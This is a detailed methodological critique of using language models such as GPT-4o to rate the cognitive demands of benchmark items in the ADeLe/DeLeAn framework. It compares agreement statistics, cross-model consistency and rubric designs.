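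O'Neill (2017) explains in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* that researchers often reset negative values to 0 on the assumption that they are sampling error, which throws away information about the worst disagreements. Zhou and colleagues appear to have done the same, because their published average for applied sciences is 0.75, and the grid would give at most 0.72 without resetting. In simulations reported in *Statistical properties of the rWG(J) index of agreement* (2001), resetting inflated a related index that covers several questions at once, though only negligibly when agreement was high. The effect can be large when agreement is poor. If two people chose among six levels at random, their agreement would average 0 without resetting and 0.47 with it.

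GPT-4o's average agreement of 0.86 with the consensus is only slightly better than the 0.83 it would have scored by being exactly one level away on every item. It would also have averaged 0.86 by matching the consensus on four items in five and differing by two levels on the fifth. The human average of 0.83 needs a different comparison because it involves three ratings per item. Ratings of 3, 3 and 4 score 0.89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 score 0.66, so the human average is a little worse than if one person had differed from the other two by one level on every item.

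One level is a considerable difference on a six-level scale. It separates high-school science from undergraduate science, and a task of a few minutes from one that may take over an hour. But one-level disagreements are common when language models use graded scales. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Google's Gemini-3-Flash judge chatbot conversations for qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness. On the four graded criteria, it matched the reference label 38–58% of the time and came within one step 85–93%. On critical thinking, GPT-4o matched the consensus 54% of the time and came within one level 98%.

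### A rater who ignores the questions

Zhou and colleagues follow the common rule that an $r_{WG}$ above 0.7 is good. That threshold is easy to pass when most items are near the middle of the scale. Suppose the true levels are 2, 3 and 4 in equal numbers, and a rater gives every item a 3 without reading it. The rater is right on a third of the items and off by one level on the rest, so the average $r_{WG}$ is $(1 + 0.83 + 0.83)/3$, or 0.89. That is higher than GPT-4o's average, even though identical ratings can't show which items are more demanding.

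The actual study gives similar results. On volume, the consensus put 45 of the 50 items at level 1, 2 or 3. A rater who answered 2 every time would score 0.83, the same as the human raters' average. GPT-4o scored 0.91, which is better by 0.08, a much smaller gap than the one between 0 and 0.91.

This happens because $r_{WG}$ uses random rating as its zero point. Few people would use 0 and 5 as often as 2 and 3, even without paying attention. James and colleagues warn that judges who share a bias, such as a preference for the middle of the scale or for flattering answers, will appear to agree for that reason alone. They propose comparing the ratings with a less even distribution that reflects the bias. Five co-authors may also share assumptions about the rubrics that outsiders lack, which would raise $r_{WG}$ too.

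One of several alternatives O'Neill reviews, $a_{WG}$, compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance possible for the same average rating. It doesn't require an assumption about how random ratings would be distributed. But it needs at least five raters per item on a six-level scale, and Zhou and colleagues had three.

### Kappa, alpha and intraclass correlation

With 50 items per scale, there is a more direct way to find out whether ratings depend on the items. Weighted kappa, a standard measure for two raters, compares the gaps between their ratings with the gaps we would expect if one rater's answers were shuffled among the items. In its most common form it squares the gaps:

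$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared gap}}{\text{mean squared gap after shuffling}}$$

Someone who gives every item the same level scores 0, because shuffling identical answers changes nothing.

On critical thinking processes, the mean squared gap between the consensus ratings and GPT-4o's is 0.52. Randomly shuffling one set of ratings across the questions would raise it to 2.78 on average, so weighted kappa is $1 - 0.52/2.78$, or 0.81. The same calculation gives about 0.81 for volume and 0.95 for natural sciences.

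| | Critical thinking | Volume | Natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items at consensus levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 13, 11, 17, 7, 1 | 0, 14, 17, 14, 4, 1 | 26, 1, 1, 3, 17, 2 |
| $r_{WG}$ of GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| $r_{WG}$ of a rater who always answers 2 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Weighted kappa of GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

So GPT-4o's ratings clearly depend on the items, and for natural sciences they do so much more closely than $r_{WG}$ suggests. Most items on that scale need either no science or undergraduate science, and GPT-4o rarely confused the two, which would be an error of four levels. On critical thinking and volume, the items' levels are closer together, so an error of one level changes the ranking of the items more. Values around 0.8 are respectable. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared nine language models with people who rated online comments for insult, violence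 and similar qualities, and found average weighted kappas of 0.70 to 0.92 between the models and the median human.

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all the items belong in one category. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the kappa paradox. Suppose two raters score 100 items that hardly ever need mind modelling. Both give 96 of them a 0, and each gives a 1 to a different two of the other four. They agree on 96% of the items, and $r_{WG}$ is 0.99, but kappa is slightly below 0. The low kappa fairly reflects that the raters never agreed on which items need any mind modelling, but it is misleading if we want to know how often a rating of 0 can be trusted.

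More than half of the natural sciences sample is at level 0, but its kappa is high because most of the other items are far from 0. This is partly because Zhou and colleagues required at least three items at every GPT-4o level, so that rare levels would appear. That rule gives a better test of the whole rubric, but it usually spreads the levels more widely than in the battery. The same annotator would probably have a lower kappa on a benchmark where nearly every item is at 0 or 1.

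Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how strongly variation in the rated material can affect a reliability coefficient. Zhu simulated a judge that marked checklist points wrongly 4.72% of the time and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. The judge was equally accurate throughout, but KR-20, a traditional reliability coefficient, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 measures something different from kappa, but both depend on how much the rated material varies as well as on the raters, so neither $r_{WG}$ nor kappa is enough without the distribution of the levels.

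Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works for any number of raters, so it would suit the three people. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people graded a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Their correctness grades were identical for 55.8% of the answers, and alpha was 0.69. Their groundedness grades were identical for 89.7%, and alpha was 0.89. Both alphas gave partial credit for adjacent grades. Fleiss' kappa, which treats every mismatch as equally bad, was lower for both correctness and groundedness. Alpha has the same problem as kappa when ratings are lopsided, and it is undefined when every rating is the same. This happened in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), where two people and a language model judged none of the responses they examined impolite.

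Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items. It can describe one rater or the average of several, and the choice makes a large difference. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, had three people rate questionnaire items for six properties, such as how far they concern a person's inner life. For five of these, alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, while the intraclass correlation for the average of the three raters ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. The second range is higher for the same ratings because averaging cancels out much of the individual error. When comparing the consensus with GPT-4o, it hardly matters whether one uses alpha with squared gaps, the intraclass correlation for a single rater or weighted kappa. On critical thinking, all three are about 0.81.

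### Does GPT-4o rate too high?

These coefficients don't show whether GPT-4o's ratings are too high or too low. This matters because if GPT-4o rated every question one level too high on a scale, every subject model's ability on that scale would also come out one level too high.

Zhou and colleagues looked for large disagreements on each item's dominant scale, the one with the highest level. GPT-4o rated some items two or more levels above the consensus, but none two or more levels below it. The researchers took the absence of large underestimates as a sign of quality. At first sight it looks more like a bias, because if large errors were equally likely in both directions, some ratings should have been far too low.

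The way the scales were chosen may explain the pattern, though. People rated each sampled item on only one of the 18 scales, the dominant one, so GPT-4o's ratings must have determined which scale that was. If GPT-4o rates an item much too high on one scale, that scale is likely to become dominant, and the comparison will include the error. An error that is much too low will probably be left out, because another scale will have a higher rating. The comparison could therefore show mostly overestimates even if GPT-4o's errors were balanced overall.

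The grids avoid this problem because they include all the sampled items, whichever scale is dominant. They do contain large errors in the other direction, such as at least two everyday knowledge items that GPT-4o rated two or more levels below the consensus. On volume, its ratings were too low for 14 items and too high for 8. On critical thinking, they were too high for 14 and too low for 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

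Agreement looks worse on two scales. On conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, the consensus put 15 items at level 2, and GPT-4o rated at least 11 of them higher. On applied sciences, the consensus put 22 items at level 0, and GPT-4o rated ten of them above 0, including at least seven at level 2 or higher. Errors on level 0 items can only be upwards, but that does not explain why so many were of two or more levels.

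One item asks for the results of fertilisation and offers ten answers. The correct one lists the fusion of sex cells, the start of cell division in the zygote, sex determination and variation within the species. People rated this question 0 for applied sciences, while GPT-4o rated it 4, the level for undergraduate knowledge. They probably disagreed less about how advanced the biology is than about which subject the question belongs to. The rubrics put biology under natural sciences and medicine under applied sciences, so the people seem to have counted the topic as biology, while GPT-4o apparently counted it as applied knowledge as well. Resetting reduces the drop this item causes in the scale's average $r_{WG}$ from 0.05 to 0.02.

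If GPT-4o often counts biology as applied science, a model that knows biology but little medicine could appear to have high ability in applied sciences. Better wording might prevent this, for instance by instructing the rater to rate a topic on only one of the two scales unless a question needs both.

When GPT-4o was itself tested on the fertilisation question, it answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues use such outcomes to judge which rating was better, but in their supplement they swap the items GPT-4o rated as easier than people did with those it rated as harder. They say it rated the items in this group as easier, and credit it for then answering them correctly, but their table shows that it rated them as harder. Its correct answers therefore favour the human ratings, if they favour either.

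Where GPT-4o failed a question that it rated as more demanding than people did, the outcome favours its rating. For example, it failed a physics question about the force on a ball rolling around the inside of a cone, which people rated 2 for calibrating knowns and unknowns and GPT-4o rated 4. But a single answer is weak evidence about either rating. GPT-4o may be able to answer many level-4 questions, and it may fail an easy one because of some other demand.

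Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o tends to fail the items on which it disagrees with people. That would be a concern, because a model that misunderstands a question might both misjudge its demands and answer it wrongly. The correlation between disagreement and failure averaged −0.06 across the 18 scales, and they conclude that there is little or no association. However, the correlations ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences. With 50 items, a correlation beyond about 0.28 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20, so we would expect about one among 18 scales, but there are five. Some scales may therefore have a real association, though not all in the same direction.

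### Are people the right standard?

Zhou and colleagues respond to such comparisons by arguing that people are not a gold standard, and they treat agreement mainly as evidence that people can understand the scales. This is reasonable where an item was beyond the raters' expertise, since a person who cannot solve a problem may misjudge what the solution requires. It is less convincing for the fertilisation question, because the rubrics specify where biology belongs.

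The reply also implies that high agreement doesn't prove the ratings are correct, because if people are sometimes wrong, GPT-4o can agree with them and be wrong too. The higher figure for GPT-4o, 0.86 against 0.83, doesn't mean that it rates better than a person either. The 0.83 measures how closely individuals agree with one another, while the 0.86 measures how closely GPT-4o agrees with a consensus, from which discussion and voting have already removed some individual errors.

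A rough calculation, which ignores the resetting of negative values, shows that we cannot tell from the published averages whether GPT-4o is more or less consistent than a human rater. An average of 0.83 implies that one person's ratings have an error variance of about 0.5. An average of 0.86 implies that the error variances of the consensus and GPT-4o add up to about 0.82. If the people's errors were independent and the consensus worked as well as averaging three ratings, its error variance would be a third of 0.5, or about 0.17. GPT-4o's would then be about 0.65, which is higher than one person's. If the consensus were no better than a single rating, GPT-4o's error variance would be about 0.32, which is lower than one person's.

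*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on the automatic scoring of students' answers, uses a fairer comparison. It treats every person's rating as an equally plausible reference and measures the model's agreement with each one, without constructing a single correct score. For ADeLe, this would mean taking the ratings the three people gave before the meeting and comparing each person's with GPT-4o's and with each of the other two people's.

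## Do the levels hold when the model or the presentation changes?

The published ADeLe levels all come from one version of GPT-4o. To see how much the levels depend on the model, Zhou and colleagues repeated the annotation with two others and kept everything else the same. One was DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with roughly a hundredth as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

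Zhou and colleagues compared each model's levels with the human consensus. They also trained new assessors on each set of levels and tested how well the assessors predicted whether the 15 subject models would succeed on further items from the same mix of benchmarks.

| Annotator | Mean $r_{WG}$ with the human consensus | $r_{WG}$ on formal sciences | Mean AUROC of the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
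| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.838 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.835 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.803 |

The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives LLaMA's mean agreement as 0.74, but the 18 values printed beside it average 0.77. For both replacement models, agreement is lowest on the formal sciences scale, where it falls below the usual threshold of 0.7.

Other scales rank differently on agreement with people when the annotator changes. DeepSeek-V3 agrees with people less than GPT-4o does on spatio-physical reasoning (0.74 against 0.89) but more on applied sciences (0.88 against 0.75). GPT-4o's tendency to count biology as an applied science may therefore be specific to that model and not a result of the rubric. On logical reasoning, LLaMA scores 0.91, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.89. The difference means little with 50 items, but LLaMA's score suggests that even a weak model can recognise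 a long chain of deduction.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on a particular annotator, provided the model is good enough. The AUROC figures support this conclusion for predicting success, but neither column of averages can show whether two annotators would give the same item the same level.

Suppose people rate an item 3, GPT-4o rates it 4 and DeepSeek-V3 rates it 2. Each model is one level from the consensus and scores 0.83, but the two models are two levels apart and would score only 0.31 with each other. Over many items, the result depends on whether the models depart from the consensus in the same direction. If their departures were uncorrelated and balanced, averages of 0.86 and 0.83 would imply an agreement of about 0.69 between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. If they always departed in opposite directions, it could be as low as 0.39, and if they departed together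 it could be close to 1. (These figures ignore the resetting of negative values.)

Equally accurate predictions are no better as evidence that the two models' levels agree, because each assessor learns from its own annotator's levels. If DeepSeek-V3 rated everything one level higher than GPT-4o, assessors trained on its levels would predict just as well. Errors on a few scales also have little effect on prediction. When Zhou and colleagues removed atypicality, volume and unguessability, the mean AUROC fell only from 0.838 to 0.827.

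### Two models rating the same items

The supplement does not compare the annotators with each other, but a later study compares two models on the DeLeAn scales. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) investigated whether questions about time test separate abilities for calculating dates and for understanding the order of events. They had GPT-4o rate questions from nine datasets on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, they repeated them with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a newer model from Google.

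The average of the 18 published $r_{WG}$ values, 0.93, is not comparable with the 0.86 for GPT-4o's agreement with people. The shares of matching and adjacent levels that Abbood and colleagues report fit $r_{WG}$ calculated with population variance, which gives higher values than the sample variance that Zhou and colleagues used. With sample variance, the average here would also be about 0.86.

The other measures show much larger differences between scales:

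| Scale | Same level | Within one level | Krippendorff's alpha | GPT-4o's mean level | Gemini's mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 27% | 45% | −0.23 | 1.96 | 0.36 |
| Verbal expression | 62% | 98% | −0.01 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 99% | 100% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 42% | 85% | 0.34 | 1.36 | 0.73 |
| Formal sciences | 62% | 78% | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.61 |
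| Atypicality | 37% | 81% | 0.59 | 2.19 | 1.67 |
| Logical reasoning | 68% | 95% | 0.68 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 63% | 97% | 0.74 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| Attention and scan | 46% | 94% | 0.76 | 1.67 | 1.16 |

The low alpha for spatial reasoning is harmless, because almost every item is at level 0 and there is little to disagree about. The low alpha for everyday knowledge reflects real disagreement. GPT-4o's ratings on that scale were 1.59 levels higher on average, and the two models' ratings were at least two levels apart on more than half the items.

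One possible reason is that some questions come with the facts needed to answer them. In one ADeLe item, a short biography of the Estonian politician Siim Kallas comes before a question about which post he held after being foreign minister. GPT-4o and the human raters both gave this item a 3 for everyday knowledge. A rater that counted only facts missing from the passage would presumably choose a much lower level. Abbood and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so their data cannot show which model applied the rubric better.

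GPT-4o's average rating was higher than Gemini's, or practically the same, on all 18 scales. A developer who rated a benchmark with GPT-4o would therefore describe it as more demanding than a developer who used Gemini with the same rubrics and questions.

Abbood and colleagues trained six small models on questions about time and found that their measured abilities rose more on knowledge scales than on logical or quantitative reasoning. This main result largely held with Gemini as the annotator, but the scale with the largest gain changed from everyday knowledge to social sciences and humanities.

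Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with a different set of rubrics written in the same style. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 items for 18 capabilities, such as planning and working memory. Agreement between the two models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.07 to 0.72 across the capabilities, and half the values were below 0.45. The researchers dropped the two scales with the lowest agreement, one for attention and inhibitory control and one for prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned).

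Prunty and colleagues describe the disagreements on the 16 remaining scales as typically small, because the models were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items. But the models were also within one level on 79% of items for the attention scale, where kappa was 0.07, so closeness alone is weak evidence that the levels hold when the model changes.

### Shuffling the answer options

The levels should also stay the same when a question changes in ways that don't affect its demands. To test one such change, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options in 200 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. The agreement between the old and new levels averaged 0.916, which they call near perfect.

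If they used sample variance here as well, $r_{WG}$ is $1 - 6d^2/35$ for two ratings $d$ levels apart, so the mean squared change was

$$\frac{35}{6}\,(1 - 0.916) \approx 0.49$$

or about half a level squared. That is what we would see if about half of the ratings moved by one level and the rest stayed put. It is also what we would see if one rating in eight moved by two levels.

Volume was the steadiest scale, at 0.97. Mind modelling was at 0.85, and everyday knowledge was far below the rest at 0.74, which is lower than it would be if every rating had moved by exactly one level. On this scale, GPT-4o's original ratings had matched the human consensus (0.83) more closely than they matched its own ratings after the shuffle, though the items were different. GPT-4o and Gemini also disagreed most on everyday knowledge, so its levels deserve the least confidence of the 18.

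To interpret the other scales, we would need to know how much GPT-4o's ratings change when it rates an unchanged question again, which Zhou and colleagues do not report. They set the temperature to 0, but that does not guarantee identical replies from a model running on a company's servers. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the reasoning that follows may then differ. If a rerun with the options in the same order also gave 0.92, the order would have no effect of its own. If it gave 1.00, the order would account for the whole change, and GPT-4o's ratings would depend on something irrelevant to how demanding the question is.

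The published index also omits the direction of the changes, which matters when levels are averaged over a whole benchmark. Random changes largely cancel in an average over 200 items, but a consistent drift would not. Shuffling is also a mild test because it keeps every word of the question and the options, so it cannot show how paraphrasing or translating the question would affect the levels.

### Rating questions that the model also answers

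GPT-4o was both an annotator and a subject model, which could make the results circular. If it overlooks a trap in a question, it may rate the question as undemanding and then answer it wrongly, which would look like a failure on an easy item when the rating was actually too low. It might also give high levels to whatever it finds hard, which would make its own results look more orderly than those of other models.

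Prunty and colleagues raise the same objection to their own method and reply that the two roles are separate. Human experts decide what counts as level 4, and the annotator only classifies items by their criteria. This answers the charge that the model invents its own standard, but the annotator could still overlook the trap. It has to work out what a solution involves before it can apply the criteria, and GPT-4o did so without seeing the reference answer.

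To check for this problem, Zhou and colleagues measured how GPT-4o's disagreements with people correlate with its failures. The correlations average −0.06. Five pass the usual threshold for significance, of which three are negative (attention, mind modelling and spatio-physical reasoning) and two are positive (applied sciences and social sciences).

These signs are hard to interpret. A positive correlation should mean that GPT-4o failed more often where it disagreed with people, and the largest correlation is 0.38, for applied sciences. On that scale, however, GPT-4o failed 7 of the 12 items that both it and people rated 0, and none of the 10 that people rated 0 and it rated higher. Either the published signs are reversed, or the discrepancy is the consensus minus GPT-4o's level, which makes overestimates negative.

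On attention, people put 26 of the items at one level, while GPT-4o spread the same items over four. It failed 1 of the 8 items it rated lowest, 2 of the 10 at the next level, 4 of the 6 at the level above that, and both of the items it rated highest. Its ratings therefore contained information about its failures that the human ratings of these items did not. They may measure the demands on attention more accurately than the human ratings do, or they may reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular.

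Swapping annotators helps separate these explanations. If the levels GPT-4o assigned were specially suited to GPT-4o, replacing them should worsen predictions about GPT-4o more than predictions about other models. With DeepSeek-V3's levels, the AUROC for GPT-4o drops by 0.005, from 0.881 to 0.876, while the average for all 15 subject models drops by 0.003. With LLaMA's levels, the drops are 0.034 for GPT-4o and 0.035 for the average. GPT-4o is the most predictable subject model whichever of the three annotators assigns the levels.

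So GPT-4o gained almost no special advantage in these predictions from being the rater. This is stronger evidence against circularity than the correlations are. But circularity could still go undetected if DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o overlook the same traps, because swapping one for the other would not reveal them.

### Repeat runs and shared errors

Research on other annotation tasks gives some idea of what the missing tests might find. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's labels as measurements and distinguishes their reliability across repeated runs of the same prompt and model, across prompts, and across models. In its demonstrations on business texts, small design choices such as prompt wording or choice of model moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

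Ratings usually look most reliable when the same model is given the same prompt again. Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, set out to have five models label 69,130 songs three times each. The models made four binary judgements about each song's narrator, such as whether the narrator has high or low self-esteem. For self-esteem, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 between repeated runs of the same model, but was 0.61 between different models. For whether the narrator seeks recognition, it was 0.47 to 0.68 within a model and 0.42 between models.

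Smith and colleagues did not fix the temperature, so their repeat runs probably varied more than GPT-4o's would at temperature 0. A lower temperature would make each model more consistent with itself but would not make different models agree more. If a rerun of the ADeLe annotation gave almost the same levels, it would therefore show that GPT-4o rates consistently, but not whether another model would assign the same levels.

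Agreement between models can also reflect shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them.

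If nine judges erred independently, they would almost never all be wrong about the same pair. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9% of such pairs. Kohli summarised the overlap with a formula for the effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

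where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Two judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.4.

We cannot apply that correlation directly to demand ratings, which are a different task. But the formula shows what to expect from Prunty and colleagues' remedy of averaging the two models' levels. Averaging reduces errors that only one model makes, such as GPT-4o's higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, but not errors that both models make.

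Shared errors can also make models look more reliable than they are. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), five models, a non-expert and a team of professional annotators labelled the same 90 entries. Two frontier models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but no model got above 0.26 with the professional team. The non-expert and the professional team reached only 0.17, so the task itself may have been poorly defined.

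Models do not always agree closely with one another, however. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports that seven models coding descriptions of synchronised behaviour agreed with one another less than human coders did on all six features. Researchers have to measure how far two annotators' errors coincide for each task, and for the DeLeAn scales that would take human ratings and at least two models' ratings of the same items. Zhou and colleagues have such data for 900 ratings, so they could compare GPT-4o's errors with DeepSeek-V3's without collecting more.

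### When a model version is retired

Companies regularly withdraw old versions of their models. Smith and colleagues ran their song study in the spring of 2025, and several of the versions they used had been retired or superseded by the time they published it. An audit in August 2026 found that 53,538 of GPT-4o-mini's replies from the third round were missing. That version was still available, so they generated replacements with the original prompt. They call these a replication rather than a recovery of the lost data, because a new run can give different labels. They could not restore the complete third round for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

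If GPT-4o's "0513" checkpoint became unavailable, ADeLe's published levels would still be usable because they are fixed numbers in a file, and anyone could keep testing new subject models on the 16,108 items. But nobody could run the missing test on unshuffled questions, or investigate a surprising level by giving the item to the same annotator again. New benchmarks would have to be rated by a different annotator, whose levels might be higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the benchmark.

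A partial solution is to have the old and new annotators rate a common set of items while both are available, then correct for the average difference on each scale. In Abbood and colleagues' data, this would work quite well for a scale such as attention, where Gemini's levels are about half a level lower but put the items in much the same order. It would not be enough for everyday knowledge, where subtracting the average difference of 1.59 levels would still leave a mean squared gap of about 1.4, larger than if the annotators were one level apart on every item.

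Researchers can keep a copy of any model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.1-8B, and run it even after its developer withdraws it. Permanently replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 would lose almost no predictive power, but DeepSeek-V3's ratings for formal sciences agree too poorly with people's ratings to be adopted without further work on that scale.

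## How much do the levels depend on how the rubric is designed?

Anyone who writes a demand rubric has to choose which capabilities to distinguish, how many levels to use, which examples to attach to each level, how to order the levels, and whether the rater judges one scale at a time or several together. DeLeAn has 18 scales of six levels, listed from lowest to highest, and GPT-4o received each scale in a separate prompt. A different design might have given the same questions different levels.

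Researchers have compared demand ratings made with different sets of capabilities, and with and without a rubric. Useful evidence on the effects of the scale's range and small wording changes comes from language models that grade answers or rate texts, though a model may use a scale differently when it rates the demands of a question.

### Rival scales on the same questions

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues test four alternatives to DeLeAn, again with GPT-4o as the annotator. The first is Miller and Tang's set of six yes-or-no categories for things people ask chatbots to do, such as summarising, reviewing work or retrieving information. The second is Bloom's taxonomy as a single scale from 1 (knowledge) to 6 (evaluation). The other two rate overall difficulty from 1 to 5, one with a rubric and one by only asking the model how difficult the item is.

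Zhou and colleagues trained assessors on each set of ratings and tested them on other items from the same tasks, on tasks not in the training data, and on whole benchmarks not in the training data. The table shows the mean AUROC.

| Ratings given to the assessor | Further items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Tang's categories | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Bloom's levels | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
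| Difficulty with a rubric | 0.704 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| Difficulty, bare question | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Miller and Tang plus bare question | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| Bloom plus bare question | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| DeLeAn with unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |

(The captions of two tables in the supplement seem to be swapped, so the last two columns follow the labels that Zhou and colleagues use for their other results.)

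Bloom's levels and Miller and Tang's categories are weak alternatives to DeLeAn because they describe the kind of task, not how hard it is. Recalling a capital city and recalling an obscure enzyme both count as knowledge in Bloom's scheme. The bare question is a stronger alternative, especially on new benchmarks, where DeLeAn's lead over it shrinks from 0.109 to 0.048.

For some subject models, assessors that use DeLeAn levels may do no better than assessors that use only the question. On new benchmarks, assessors that used DeepSeek-V3's DeLeAn levels scored 0.673 for o1 and 0.711 for o1-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Assessors that used only the question scored 0.672 and 0.713. GPT-4o's DeLeAn levels might do slightly better than DeepSeek-V3's for these two models, as they do on average (0.747 against 0.739).

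The comparison also favours DeLeAn because its 19 inputs let an assessor make much finer distinctions, regardless of how well its rubrics are written. An assessor with one five-level rating can make at most five different predictions, and when a success and a failure share a level, AUROC counts the pair as half right. A two-level rating that split the items into equal halves, with success rates of 80% and 40%, would score only 0.71.

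The assessor may also learn to recognise which benchmark an item comes from. TruthQuest's knights-and-knaves puzzles probably have a distinctive profile. An assessor trained on enough of them could predict the usual success rate on TruthQuest without learning what makes one puzzle harder than another. That would not help with a benchmark missing from the training data, which could be one reason the lead shrinks there.

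A fairer test of the rubrics would use 18 questions without descriptions or anchors, each asking only how much of one named capability an item needs. If the answers predicted success as well as the DeLeAn levels do, the choice of capabilities would explain the levels' predictive power, rather than the descriptions and anchors.

### Why did the bare question beat its rubric?

Comparing the two difficulty ratings comes closest to testing a rubric directly, since each gives the assessor one number from 1 to 5. For all 15 subject models, the rating made without a rubric predicted success on further items better than the rating made with one, by 0.006 to 0.041.

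Zhou and colleagues describe the bare rating as the annotator's own sense of difficulty. The bare question's advantage in predicting GPT-4o's own results was 0.015, the second smallest of the 15. It should have been the largest if GPT-4o were simply reporting what it finds hard.

The rubric's definition of difficulty is a better explanation. Under this definition, difficulty combines cognitive processes, such as attention and reasoning, with the knowledge an item requires. The definition does not mention the number of answer options or how unusual the item is, both of which affect success. A model that answers the question without the rubric can consider both.

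The examples may also have been unhelpful, because those at levels 4 and 5 don't resemble the hard mathematics problems or medical examination questions that are common in the battery. The level 4 examples are tracking three orange spheres among 20 red ones, following a story told from several viewpoints, and evaluating a proposal for longer school lunches. The level 5 examples are watching four airport video feeds, reading a modernist novel, and analysing an economic study. To choose between the two levels for an Olympiad problem, GPT-4o had to compare it with these tasks.

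A third possibility is that the rubric made GPT-4o put more items at the same one or two levels, which would lower AUROC by creating ties. Counting the items at each level under both versions would show whether this happened.

A rubric can still be worth having even if it predicts slightly less well. Without one, nothing defines what a 4 means, so different models may use it for different levels of demand. One could test this by having DeepSeek-V3 rate the questions with and without the rubric, then checking whether its ratings agree more closely with GPT-4o's when both models use the rubric.

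### Another set of 18 capabilities

Prunty and colleagues wanted to describe the basic abilities that employers can take for granted in adults but not in AI systems. Their 18 scales cover four kinds of memory, four aspects of executive control (such as planning and working memory), four aspects of understanding objects and space, three social and communicative abilities, and three general ones, including causal reasoning.

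There is only one scale for factual knowledge, semantic memory, whereas DeLeAn has five. A hard law question and a hard chemistry question could therefore have the same level, and a system's results would not show which subject it was weak in. However, DeLeAn has no separate scale for planning or for remembering events.

The two sets also divide social understanding differently. DeLeAn has a single scale for what others believe, want or feel. Prunty and colleagues wrote one rubric for theory of mind, which covers goals, beliefs and desires, and another for emotion perception and empathy. The boundary between their two rubrics is unclear in places, since one of the level-1 examples for theory of mind involves recognizing an emotion, inferring that a child who cries after dropping an ice cream is upset.

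The Sally–Anne task shows how much a rubric's wording can affect a level. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the task may be level 4 for mind modelling. In Prunty and colleagues' theory of mind rubric, level 1 covers obvious intentions, perceptions and feelings but not hidden beliefs. Sally's false belief about the marble is hidden, so the task should be level 2 or higher. But Prunty and colleagues also intended level 1 for demands that most adults would meet, and most adults can say where Sally will look, which would make the task level 1.

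Their level 0 includes tasks where other people are present but their thoughts are irrelevant. That rule seems to cover many knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver only has to work out which statements are true. The DeLeAn rubric uses an anchor for such puzzles instead of a rule.

#### From 18 scales to eight

To build their battery, Prunty and colleagues first had GPT-4o rate 200 random items from each dataset. They used these ratings to decide how many items to take from each, giving 70% weight to the levels GPT-4o had found and 30% to an even spread of levels, so that rare high levels would appear. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash then rated the resulting items, which came from 22 benchmarks.

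The two models agreed best on theory of mind, emotion and spatial reasoning. Their Spearman rank correlation was 0.81 for theory of mind, but only 0.39 for working memory and 0.38 for mental simulation. A rater can see in the text whether a question involves other people or positions in space, but has to imagine how much a solver would need to hold in mind. The choice of items probably also contributed to this difference, because many involve no other people, which both models can easily recognise.

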